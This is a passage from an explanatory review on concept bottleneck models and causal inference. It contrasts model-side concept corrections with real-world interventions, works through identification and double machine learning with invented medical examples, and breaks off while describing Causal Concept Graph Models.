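# Interpretable concept structure and causal discovery in black-box models

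## Concept-based models and the causal vocabulary

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model whose output people can trace back to terms they already use, such as "bone spur" for a knee X-ray or "black wing" for a photograph of a bird. Each of these terms names a concept, which is a variable with a meaning people share. Most neural networks instead turn pixels into an answer through millions of numerical weights. A trained network of this kind is called a black box because its steps from input to answer are not in terms a person can follow. Concept-based methods either build named concepts into those steps or fit them to the network after training. A user can then see the concepts behind a prediction, change one of them, and check whether the prediction changes.

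Causal inference also studies how changing one thing affects another, and it has an exact language for this. Causal discovery, a branch of this field, infers from data and assumptions which variables cause which. Some researchers think a concept-based model that responds sensibly to changes should have picked up some of the world's causal structure, while others think it does not need to. They disagree partly because the literatures on concept-based models and causal inference use the word "intervention" for different acts.

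### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) starts with the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades knee osteoarthritis. Suppose the model grades an X-ray as severe partly because it has detected a bone spur, but the radiologist can see that the spur is an artefact of the image. With an ordinary network, she can do little except distrust the grade, because no part of the network is labelled "bone spur" for her to correct.

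Their remedy, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), has two parts. The first part, g, takes the input x (the pixels) and returns k numbers, one for each concept on a list people drew up in advance. The second part, f, takes those k numbers and returns the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), and f never receives the image. The radiologist can overwrite the score for "bone spur", leave the other scores alone and run f again. Replacing a predicted concept value with the true one is a concept correction, which papers usually call a test-time intervention.

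Turning an ordinary network into a CBM takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have k neurons, then add a penalty during training that pulls each neuron towards the label for its concept. Labelling the data takes more work, since every training example needs its concept labels c as well as its answer y. Once trained, the model needs only x. The first part, g, stays as opaque as any other network, so a user can see that the model scored the spur highly but not how the pixels led to that score.

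In the knee test case, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity scale that they reduced to four levels, from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also scored features such as narrowing of the joint space and spurs at particular places on the bone. The team kept ten of these features as concepts and dropped eight that almost never appeared. For the birds, they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Crowdworkers had labelled the attributes unreliably, so the team took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, for example, every crow counted as black-winged. As a result, concept labels can vary among knees with the same grade but not among birds of the same species.

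There are three ways to train the parts. L_Y is the penalty on a wrong answer and L_C is the penalty on wrong concepts, both summed over the training examples. The table shows what each scheme minimises and the errors Koh and colleagues measured on images held back from training. The knee figure is the root-mean-square error of the grade, and the bird figure is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

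| Scheme | What it minimises | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; separately, L_Y(f(c), y) for f | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g; then, with g fixed, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) for both at once | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Ordinary network | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.175 |

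The independent scheme trains f on true concept labels, though in use f receives g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training lets f adapt to those imperfections. Joint training also lets g adjust the concept scores in whatever way helps the answer, with the weight λ setting how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and only 0.01 for the birds, so the joint model's advantage on birds came with a light penalty for concept errors. Later work links g's freedom to adjust the scores to leakage, meaning information in a concept's score beyond what its label means.

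Researchers built attribute-based classifiers for faces and animals around 2009, but end-to-end networks soon outperformed them. Koh and colleagues' 2020 figures are now dated, but they mattered at the time because they showed that a concept bottleneck need not reduce accuracy. On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On the bird data, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by two to seven percentage points.

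They also tried an easier approach, looking for the concepts inside the ordinary network after training. A linear probe (a simple model that predicts a concept from the network's internal activations) got 9% of bird attributes wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee data, its average concept error was 0.68, against 0.53. At least in these two cases, a network not trained on the concepts did not represent them in an easily readable form.

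### Variants and growth

The need for concept labels on every training image held the approach back. As *CHOQOLATE* (2026) recounts, models trained to match images with text removed that constraint. CLIP, the most widely used of them, can score an image against any phrase. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) surveys more than 100 works on CBMs, including two from 2020, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images. Most use a linear f, so that a user can read how much each concept contributes, but no training scheme dominates.

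Three variants come up often. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a learned vector instead of a single score and still needs concept labels, according to the comparison of methods in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). A post-hoc CBM adds concepts to a trained network by finding a direction in the network's internal activations for each concept and training a new final layer on those directions. A label-free CBM uses a language model to name the concepts. In the original version, GPT-3 generated descriptive phrases from the class names, and a text-image model scored images against those phrases.

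In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that many recent variants use a plain matrix multiplication both to get from the image features to the concepts and to get from the concepts to the answer. The two matrices multiply out to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier, whatever its concepts are called. To test this, they replaced the concept list with random strings, and then with terms from Roman law, and the linear model still classified over 85% of pictures correctly on a 100-class image set. When they put a non-linear step before the concepts, an irrelevant list lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. So the bottleneck shape does not by itself guarantee that the model's answers depend on what the concept names mean.

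Concept-based models have become more accurate since 2020, though unevenly. Tapli and colleagues report 86.7% accuracy on the bird dataset, compared with about 80% for the best of the original bottleneck models. On the 100-class dataset, their best model reached 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for an unconstrained linear classifier on the same image features. On Places365, a harder set of scene photographs, one of their comparisons still shows a gap of 35% to 47%.

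One reason a gap can remain is that the concepts leave something out. The design assumes that the image adds no information about y once c is known, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". A complete concept set meets this condition because it contains everything needed to determine the answer. If the set is incomplete, the model must either lose accuracy or get the missing information by some other path.

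### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The condition y ⊥ x | c is a statement about probabilities, with no causes in it. To talk about causes, researchers most often use a structural causal model, or SCM. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, an SCM has four ingredients:

- background variables U, which factors outside the model determine;
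- variables of interest V, which the model accounts for;
- one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background variables;
- a probability distribution over U.

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graphs here contain no loops, so no variable indirectly causes itself.

Each function stands for a separate mechanism, so we can replace one without changing the others. A do-intervention makes such a replacement. Writing do(B = 7) means that an experimenter holds B at 7, so B no longer takes its value from its usual causes. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, works through a small case in which A equals a background number u, B equals A plus another background number, and C equals 2B, so the graph is A → B → C. Under do(B = 7), C is 14 and A is still u. The graph loses the arrow into B but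 keeps the arrow out of it. Makhija also gives a computer-checked proof that replacing the function and deleting the incoming arrows always leave the same set of dependencies.

An observer who sees that B is 7 learns something about A, because A and the background number must add up to 7. Setting B to 7 gives no information about A, because the experimenter has broken the connection between them.

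Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this framework, sorts questions into three levels: association (what does seeing X tell me about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if I set X?), and counterfactuals (given what did happen, what would Y have been had X been different?). *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that intervention questions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past.

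In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, one drug looks different at each of the three levels. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure appears only in resistant patients, and in nearly all of them. Doctors usually prescribe the drug when they see high blood pressure and withhold it otherwise. The drug always saves resistant patients and always kills the rest. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

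At the first level the drug looks excellent: 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. At the second level it looks harmful, because 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it and 40% would if nobody did. The drug looks excellent in the records because doctors mostly gave it to people who were resistant anyway. The third level concerns particular patients. Of those who went untreated and died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken the drug, so the doctors were mostly right to withhold it from them.

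Someone who knows all the functions can compute all of these numbers, but someone with only the hospital's records cannot. The same limit applies well beyond this example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, complete data at one level cannot answer some questions at the next. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why this happens at the lowest step. A correlation between A and B fits equally well with A causing B and with something else causing both.

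### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Three variables are enough to show the problem. In the chain A → B → C, the probability of any combination of values is P(a)·P(b|a)·P(c|b). P(a)·P(b|a) equals P(b)·P(a|b), since both are the probability of a and b together. Substituting gives P(b)·P(a|b)·P(c|b), the formula for the fork A ← B → C. The same swap on b and c gives P(c)·P(b|c)·P(a|b), the formula for the reversed chain A ← B ← C. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use this argument to show that the three graphs are equivalent. Each can produce any data that the others can. All three imply that A and C are independent given B, and none implies any other independence.

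The graphs still disagree about what happens when somebody acts. Bareinboim and colleagues build a chain and a reversed chain out of coin flips, and the construction extends to the fork. Let the first variable in each graph be a fair coin, and let each later variable copy its direct cause with a 10% chance of error. The joint probabilities come out identical, and the effects do not:

| Graph | C = 1 after seeing A = 1 | C = 1 after setting A = 1 | A = 1 after setting B = 1 | C = 1 after setting B = 1 |
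|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 82% | 82% | 50% | 90% |
| A ← B ← C | 82% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| A ← B → C | 82% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

One experiment on B would distinguish the rows, but more observations would not, because they can supply only the first column.

The collider, A → B ← C, is the exception among three-variable graphs in which B links A and C. A and C are independent at first but generally become dependent once B is known. (If a dead battery or an empty tank can stop a car, learning that a stopped car's battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.) This pattern is visible in data. Verma and Pearl showed that, in general, two loop-free graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked. A set of graphs that agree in this way is a Markov equivalence class. The criterion is still standard,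 as in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026).

The same result gives a method for causal discovery. For every pair of variables, the method searches for a set of other variables that makes the two independent, and it links the pair if there is none. It then finds the colliders and adds their arrowheads. Finally, it orients any other link for which one of the two directions would create a new collider or a loop. The data cannot orient the links that remain. The method assumes that the independences in the data come from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. If there are unmeasured common causes, two variables may be linked even though neither causes the other. Discovery from observational data therefore usually ends with a partly directed graph, and getting a single graph requires experiments or further assumptions, such as knowledge of which event came first.

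### What changes when someone changes a concept

A CBM learns from this kind of observational data, and its builder fixes in advance that information runs from the concepts c to the answer y. In the bird model it runs from wing colour to species, although in nature a bird's species does more to determine its wing colour than the reverse, and changing the colour would not change the species. This mismatch does not make the model a worse classifier.

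Koh and colleagues study what happens to the prediction when someone changes a concept's value inside the model, and they explicitly make no claim about changing the concept in reality. In their hypothetical example, swelling correlates strongly with the severity of arthritis but does not cause it, so inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not produce the disease. A CBM can still use swelling as evidence, and replacing a wrong swelling score with the right one can improve the predicted grade.

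The radiologist's correction still fits the definition of a do-intervention. The model is a system of known functions, in which the image determines the concept scores and the scores determine the grade. When she sets the spur score to zero, that score no longer depends on the image, and f computes the grade from the corrected scores. The resulting change in the output is a model-side effect. A surgeon who removes a real spur also performs a do-intervention, but on a different variable in a different system, and any resulting change in the patient's disease is a world-side effect. The two effects are easier to confuse in the knee case than in most, because radiologists use spurs to assign the grade. Removing a spur could therefore lower the grade even if the joint were no healthier.

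Papers on both sides write "we intervened on the concept" for these two acts. What did they change, the model or the world?

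## How interpreting a model differs from identifying and estimating a causal effect

Changing a concept in a model can have a very different effect from changing it in the world, even when the model predicts as well as any model could. Two invented medical examples show how this happens, the first involving a symptom of a disease and the second a treatment that doctors give mostly to their sickest patients.

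### A symptom that predicts the disease

Suppose 20% of people have a joint disease. It causes swelling in 80% of them, and 10% of healthy people have swelling for unrelated reasons. Out of 1,000 people, 160 are sick with swelling, 40 are sick without it, 80 are healthy with swelling and 720 are healthy without it. Of the 240 people with swelling, 160 (66.7%) are sick, compared with 40 (5.3%) of the 760 without it.

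If swelling is a model's only input, the best probabilities it can give are 0.667 for people with swelling and 0.053 for everyone else. Switching the concept from "absent" to "present" then raises the output by 0.61. This is the model-side effect, which anyone can measure directly by running the model twice.

In the world, the swelling has no causal effect on whether people are sick. A drug that removed the swelling from all 240 people would leave the same 200 people sick. In do-notation, P(sick | do(swelling)) and P(sick | do(no swelling)) are both 0.2.

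As with the knee model, correcting a misread concept still makes the predictions more accurate. Suppose the software misses the swelling in some patients and gives them a 0.053 probability of being sick. When a doctor notices the mistake and changes "absent" to "present", the probability rises to 0.667. If we count a sick patient as 1 and a healthy one as 0, the average squared error for these patients falls from 0.60 to 0.22.

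Zhao and Hastie (2019) give a school example of this in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose that the hours a student spends studying determine her grade. A teacher who has only the grades can estimate the hours from them, perhaps quite well, but adding a few points to a grade would not change how long the student studied.

### A treatment that looks harmful

In the second example, half of the patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients.

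| Patients | Treated | Recovered with treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 240 (48%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

A model that uses treatment alone gives the chance of recovery as 0.62 − 0.14 × treated, where "treated" is 1 or 0. The model is easy to read, and both its numbers describe the records correctly. Yet the treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both mild and severe cases. Treated patients do worse overall because most of them were already severely ill before treatment.

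To find the effect of the treatment, an analyst first has to choose an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. Here the estimand is the recovery rate if everyone received the treatment minus the rate if nobody did, or P(recover | do(treated)) − P(recover | do(untreated)).

The next step is identification, which means showing that the available kind of data and the stated assumptions fix the estimand's value. Write t for treatment and s for severity. By the ordinary rules of probability,

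P(recover | do(t)) = Σₛ P(recover | do(t), s) · P(s | do(t)).

The records contain neither term on the right, because nobody ran the experiment. Two assumptions replace them with terms that the records do contain:

- Severity comes before treatment, so treating a patient does not change it, and P(s | do(t)) = P(s).
- Among equally severe patients, the ones doctors chose to treat would have fared no differently from the others under the same care. So P(recover | do(t), s) = P(recover | t, s).

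The formula becomes Σₛ P(recover | t, s) · P(s). This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 without it, so the effect is +0.10. The raw comparison gives −0.14 because it weights the same four recovery rates by P(s | t), and 80% of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of untreated patients.

After identifying the effect, the analyst estimates it from a finite sample. With 200 patients in these proportions, the adjusted estimate has a standard error of about 0.078. A 95% confidence interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.05 to 0.25, so the analyst could not be sure that the treatment helps. With 20,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.008 and the interval narrows to between 0.08 and 0.12. The larger sample also makes the raw comparison more precise, reducing its standard error from 0.070 to 0.007, but the estimate settles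 on the wrong value, −0.14.

### Why the records cannot confirm the adjustment

The assumptions behind the +0.10 came from knowledge of how the hospital works. Suppose instead that doctors had picked patients for treatment at random, that someone recorded severity a week later, and that the treatment had made many mild cases severe. Every number in the table could be the same, for the same reason that a chain and a fork can produce the same data. But the treatment's total effect would now be −0.14, because it includes the harm from making cases severe. The +0.10 would be only the part of the effect that does not pass through severity, so an analyst who adjusted for severity would recommend a harmful treatment.

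The usual rule for choosing what to adjust for is Pearl's back-door criterion. As Zhao and Hastie state it, no adjustment variable may be a direct or indirect effect of the treatment, and together the variables must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Severity meets the criterion if it came before treatment and is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the recovery, but not if it came afterwards.

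Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a chain or a fork blocks the path, but adjusting for a collider opens it. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph in which one variable is both a common cause of treatment and outcome and a collider on another path between them. Adjusting for that variable alone closes the first path and opens the second.

*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion. In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) argues that the problem is general in the settings where modern machine learning does best, which have many proxies for the variables of interest. In these settings, many incompatible mechanisms produce nearly the same observed relationships, so neither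 accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is good evidence that a model has found the true mechanism.

### Readable or opaque, identified or not

Whether people can read a model is a separate question from whether a number taken from it is an identified effect, so there are four combinations. The table shows all four for the treatment example, under the original assumption that severity came first.

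| | Effect identified | Effect not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Recovery = 0.70 + 0.10 × treated − 0.40 × severe | Recovery = 0.62 − 0.14 × treated |
| Opaque model | Double machine learning, with severity among the variables it adjusts for | A neural network that predicts recovery from records with no information on severity |

The two readable models differ by one term. The longer one reproduces all four recovery rates exactly, and the argument about severity justifies reading its 0.10 as a causal effect. That argument does not justify reading the −0.40 as the effect of severity, because an analyst would also need to rule out common causes of severity and recovery, such as age. So identification applies to a particular quantity and not to a model as a whole.

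In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define their field as using machine-learning models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They call causal inference "related, but distinct", because interpretation generally describes relationships that are not causal. They add that an interpretation can go wrong because the model fits the data badly (poor predictive accuracy) or because the interpretation misdescribes what the model has learned (poor descriptive accuracy).

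The −0.14 model has neither fault. Its formula is a complete description of it, and no model with treatment as its only input could predict better. The mistake comes later, when someone reads the −0.14 as the effect of giving the treatment. Murdoch and colleagues suggest treating such relationships as possible causal ones, to analyse with the methods of causal inference and then confirm by experiment. (Some researchers hold that claims about a network's own internals need identification too, but the effects in question there are model-side ones.)

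### Double machine learning, step by step

An analyst can estimate an identified causal effect using models that nobody can read. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that uses these models only for prediction, where the analyst can check them against new cases, and then obtains the effect from a simple calculation.

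In the simplest version, the outcome Y equals θD + g(X) plus noise. D is the treatment, and θ is the effect the analyst wants. X is everything she needs to adjust for, which could be hundreds of variables or the text of a medical record. The function g describes how X affects the outcome, and it can have almost any shape. The procedure, which Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, present in a general form, goes like this:

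1. Split the patients at random into several groups, say five.
2. Set one group aside. On the other four, train one model to predict the outcome from X and another to predict the treatment from X. They can be random forests, neural networks or anything else that predicts well.
3. For each patient in the group set aside, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual outcome and the predicted treatment from the actual treatment. The differences are called residuals.
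4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group has had its turn.
5. Pool all the patients and fit a straight line to the outcome residuals against the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

In the treatment example, X is severity. Good models would predict a 20% chance of treatment and a 72% chance of recovery for mild cases, and 80% and 38% for severe cases. The residuals are as follows.

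| Patients | Treatment residual | Average outcome residual |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 |
| Mild, untreated | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.70 − 0.72 = −0.02 |
| Severe, treated | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02 |
| Severe, untreated | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.30 − 0.38 = −0.08 |

In every row the outcome residual is a tenth of the treatment residual, so the slope is 0.10. The treatment residual is the part of the doctors' decision that severity does not explain. The method uses only that part, so it compares patients who were equally ill.

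Training two models instead of one reduces the bias caused by errors in their predictions. Machine-learning methods introduce such errors by pulling predictions towards the average to guard against overfitting. A simpler approach is to learn only g, subtract it from the outcome and regress what remains on the treatment. Suppose the learned g is four percentage points too low for mild cases and four too high for severe ones. The simpler approach then gives 0.076 instead of 0.10, because the errors are correlated with who received the treatment. If both models in the double procedure are off by the same four points, the slope is 0.089. Halving all the errors halves the bias of the simpler approach, from 0.024 to 0.012, but cuts the bias of the double procedure to about a quarter, from 0.011 to 0.003.

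Chernozhukov and colleagues prove this in general. The bias in the simpler approach is proportional to the error in one model, whereas the bias in the double procedure depends on the product of two errors, which is very small when both are small. A common benchmark is that each model's error should shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of patients n grows. This is a much weaker requirement than n^(−1/2), the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks.

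Setting a group aside deals with a different problem, which is that a flexible model partly memorises its training cases, so its errors on those cases are related to the noise in their outcomes. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a related setting with 200 instruments, which are variables that can influence the outcome only through the treatment. The true effect was zero. When the same data were used for both training and estimation, boosted trees, a flexible prediction method, gave an average estimate of 0.37, and the confidence intervals never contained the true value. When the data were split, the average estimate was −0.02 and the intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

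The procedure has practical limits. Ahrens and colleagues point out that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) benchmark if X is high-dimensional and g has no simplifying structure. They also reanalysed an online labour market study whose controls included the text of job advertisements, and found that different reasonable choices of learning method led to substantively different conclusions.

They also warn that no estimation method can replace reasoning about the estimand and the identifying assumptions. If the hospital's records left out severity and everything related to it, double machine learning would give −0.14 with a small standard error.

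### When a model's response to a changed feature is causal

Many people who have trained a black-box model would like to estimate a causal effect simply by changing one input and watching the output. A partial dependence plot does this systematically. To draw one for treatment, an analyst sets "treated" to 1 for every patient in the data, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model and averages the outputs, then repeats the process with 0. For a model g, a feature value x and n patients with other features cᵢ, the height of the plot at x is (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, cᵢ).

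Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same formula as the back-door adjustment. If g(x, c) is the true average outcome for patients with those features, the plot averages it over everyone's c, exactly as the adjustment formula averages over severity. With the longer readable model from the treatment example, the plot shows 0.60 for treated and 0.50 for untreated, and the difference is the correct +0.10. Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading:

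- a model that predicts well;
- enough knowledge of the causal graph to establish that the remaining features satisfy the back-door criterion;
- a suitable visual tool, such as the plot.

The swelling model meets the first and third requirements, and its plot shows a difference of 0.61. The model fails the second requirement because the disease causes the swelling, so the arrow from disease to swelling is a back-door path with no variable on it to adjust for.

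Zhao and Hastie also tried the method on housing data from 506 areas of Boston. In the raw data, houses farther from the main employment centres cost more. With everything else held fixed, a random forest predicted lower prices at greater distances, mostly in areas very close to the city. Both trends may be causal, because living near the centre may also bring things that lower prices, such as crime, which are part of the total effect of distance but not its direct effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show a kind of direct effect on the model's output, and proposes a separate plot for the total effect, in which the other features respond to the change according to a causal model.

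Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, look for conditions that do not require the whole graph. They take the change in a model's output when a yes-or-no feature goes from 0 to 1 and average it over the data. According to their main theorem, this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four things hold:

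- the independences in the data match those implied by the causal graph;
- the model has learned the true conditional probabilities;
- there are no unobserved variables;
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome.

The swelling model does not meet the last condition. Cheng and colleagues argue that experts can usually check that condition, since knowing what came before the outcome is much easier than knowing how all the features affect one another.

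An analyst can use the theorem to identify which features are direct causes, but not whether they raise or lower the outcome. In the treatment-only model, where severity is an unobserved common cause, the average change of −0.14 correctly marks treatment as a direct cause but has the wrong sign. The average change can also be zero for a feature that affects every patient, if it helps some and harms others and the changes cancel out. The theorem's conditions do not fully rule this out.

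Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on data simulated from random graphs. With every variable observed, the features that changed the output matched the true direct causes 93% to 99% of the time. This fell to as low as 84% when they hid some variables but kept traces of them among the features, and to between 69% and 74% when they hid six direct causes that left no trace. They also found that two equally accurate models can respond quite differently to the same change. On simulated car-insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest both reached 98.6% accuracy. The six features that most affected the logistic regression all came from true direct causes of the repair cost, but only three of the random forest's top six did.

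A single, highly accurate model can also mislead readers about causes. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, generated data from a known causal graph with five features and fitted a linear model that explained 94% of the variation in the outcome. All five coefficients were about one third in magnitude, although only two of the features caused the outcome.

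Another of their examples shows the difference between a model's behaviour and the world even more clearly. They trained a model on 20 features that were pure noise. A method that measures how much each feature changes the model's output correctly showed that the model relied on several of them, while a method that measures how much each feature helps the model predict new cases correctly showed that none of them helped.

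Molnar and colleagues accept the causal reading of partial dependence under conditions like Zhao and Hastie's, but they warn of a practical problem when features are related. If doctors had treated every severe case, the plot would still use the model's predictions for severe, untreated patients, even though the training data contained no such patients. Causal inference rules this out by assuming overlap, which means that there are both treated and untreated patients at every value of the other variables.

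### Opacity and the link to the world

Philosophers of science have debated a related distinction between not knowing how a model works and not knowing how it relates to the phenomenon it models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan calls the second problem "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world through neural networks.

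She begins with a fully transparent model. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board soon became segregated. Despite its transparency, the model showed only how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. It could not explain segregation in any real city until researchers had evidence that such preferences influence where people live.

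Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Its link is strong, because doctors know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts a range of diseases from medical records. Its link is weaker. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test indicated little. This suggests the model partly tracked doctors' decisions rather than the disease. The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with 91% accuracy for men on one measure. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and photographic conventions. Sullivan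 considers this network's link very weak.

Link uncertainty is a broader idea than lack of identification. The mole classifier has a strong link, but bleaching a mole would not cure the cancer. Similarly, in the swelling model, doctors could know exactly why swelling indicates the disease, and removing the swelling would still have no effect on the disease. A good link can therefore justify using a model for diagnosis without justifying any claim about treatment.

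Michael Tamir and Elay Shech replied that such models let people understand relationships among features in the data, and that it is inappropriate to expect causal explanations from them as well. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, answers that scientists use those relationships to learn about the world. But she agrees that the models only suggest hypotheses, and that other research must test these to provide causal support. One of her examples is a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but it resulted from how the hospital already treated these patients, so the network was a poor guide to treating them.

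Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misplaced the difficulty. Sullivan compares machine-learning models to simplified "toy" models like Schelling's, a comparison she defends further in *Do ML models represent their targets?* Jensen objects that a machine-learning model, unlike a toy model, starts from data about the real world, so it already has an empirical link. Jensen says we lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies it has found, and calls this "mechanism uncertainty". This fits both medical examples well, because the link between swelling and disease, or between treatment and recovery, is plain in the records, and the doubt is about what produces it.

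Another weakness of Sullivan's comparison of the three networks is that it shows the link matters when opacity stays the same, but doesn't show that opacity does no harm. If nobody can tell whether Deep Patient is using signs of disease or doctors' testing habits, it is harder to know which link needs evidence. Sullivan takes more account of this problem in her later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, where she argues that when mistakes would do more harm, researchers need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about how it works.

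## The view that a transparent model need not match the world's causes

Koh and colleagues intervene on a concept's predicted value within the model, "not on that concept in reality". They count it as an advantage that a concept bottleneck model can therefore use concepts, such as swelling, that predict the answer without causing it. Someone who wants the model to follow real causes can still choose its concepts accordingly.

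The effect of correcting a concept depends on how information flows inside the model. Koh and colleagues contrast the concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a network that predicts the concepts and the answer separately from the same image. That network may predict the concepts accurately, but overwriting one has no effect on the answer, because the network doesn't use the concepts to compute it. If a network computes the answer from both the concepts and the image, correcting a concept does affect the answer. But nobody can change one concept in isolation, because the image also affects the answer directly.

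For corrections to work, the predicted concepts must also match the true ones. A builder can check this on held-out images, but Koh and colleagues warn that a model relying on accidental correlations will still score well if those images contain the same correlations. These conditions concern the model and its labels, and none requires a concept to cause the answer.

### Causal opacity and causal discovery

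Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, develop this into a general position. They call a model causally opaque if its users cannot say how its output would respond to a change in one of its variables. To test for this, they apply Pearl's three levels to the model itself. A user who knows only which outputs go with which inputs has no causal understanding of it. Full understanding also requires being able to say what the model would predict if someone fixed a patient's age at over 50, and what it would have predicted for a specific patient had she been younger.

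Causal discovery is the attempt to identify the mechanisms that produced the data. Dominici and colleagues argue that overcoming causal opacity neither implies nor requires it. Their example is a model that predicts smoking from lung cancer, and heart attack from smoking. Its users can work out that entering "lung cancer" raises the predicted chance of smoking and then of a heart attack, and that overriding "smoker" with "non-smoker" lowers the predicted chance of a heart attack but leaves lung cancer unchanged. These statements describe the model correctly but would be wrong as claims about medical causes, since smoking causes lung cancer and removing a tumour does not change a patient's smoking history.

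The reversed arrow need not make the predictions worse. If smoking is the only link between the two diseases, the true causal structure is a fork (lung cancer ← smoking → heart attack), while the model is a chain (lung cancer → smoking → heart attack). As described earlier, Verma and Pearl showed that these two graphs can produce exactly the same data, so someone who only wants predictions has no reason to prefer the fork.

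Dominici and colleagues also describe a simple model that estimates the risk of a heart attack from age and income. The model has an arrow from income to heart attacks, although in their example income has no direct effect on them. A variant also uses gender to estimate income. Anyone who reads the variant's rules can see this and delete the arrow from gender to income, without knowing what causes heart attacks.

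The view is most persuasive when the question is about the model itself. A perfect causal account of the economy would not show whether a lender's model uses gender. Matching the world can even be the wrong goal. If gender affects income because employers discriminate, a model that copied the real mechanism would include that effect. Dominici and colleagues point out that the model's builders may prefer one that departs from a biased world.

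### How a Causal Concept Graph Model works

An ordinary CBM has an arrow from every concept to the answer and none between concepts. In a model that sets insurance premiums, overwriting "smoker" would leave the predicted health conditions unchanged. Dominici and colleagues designed the Causal Concept Graph Model (Causal CGM) to remove this restriction. It puts the concepts and the answer in one list of k variables and learns which of them to compute from which others:

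1. A neural network turns the image into two vectors for each variable, c⁺ for the case where the variable is present and c⁻ for the case where it is absent.
2. A classifier reads the two vectors and makes a first guess v′, the probability that the variable is present. The model then blends the vectors into v′c⁺ + (1 − v′)c⁻.
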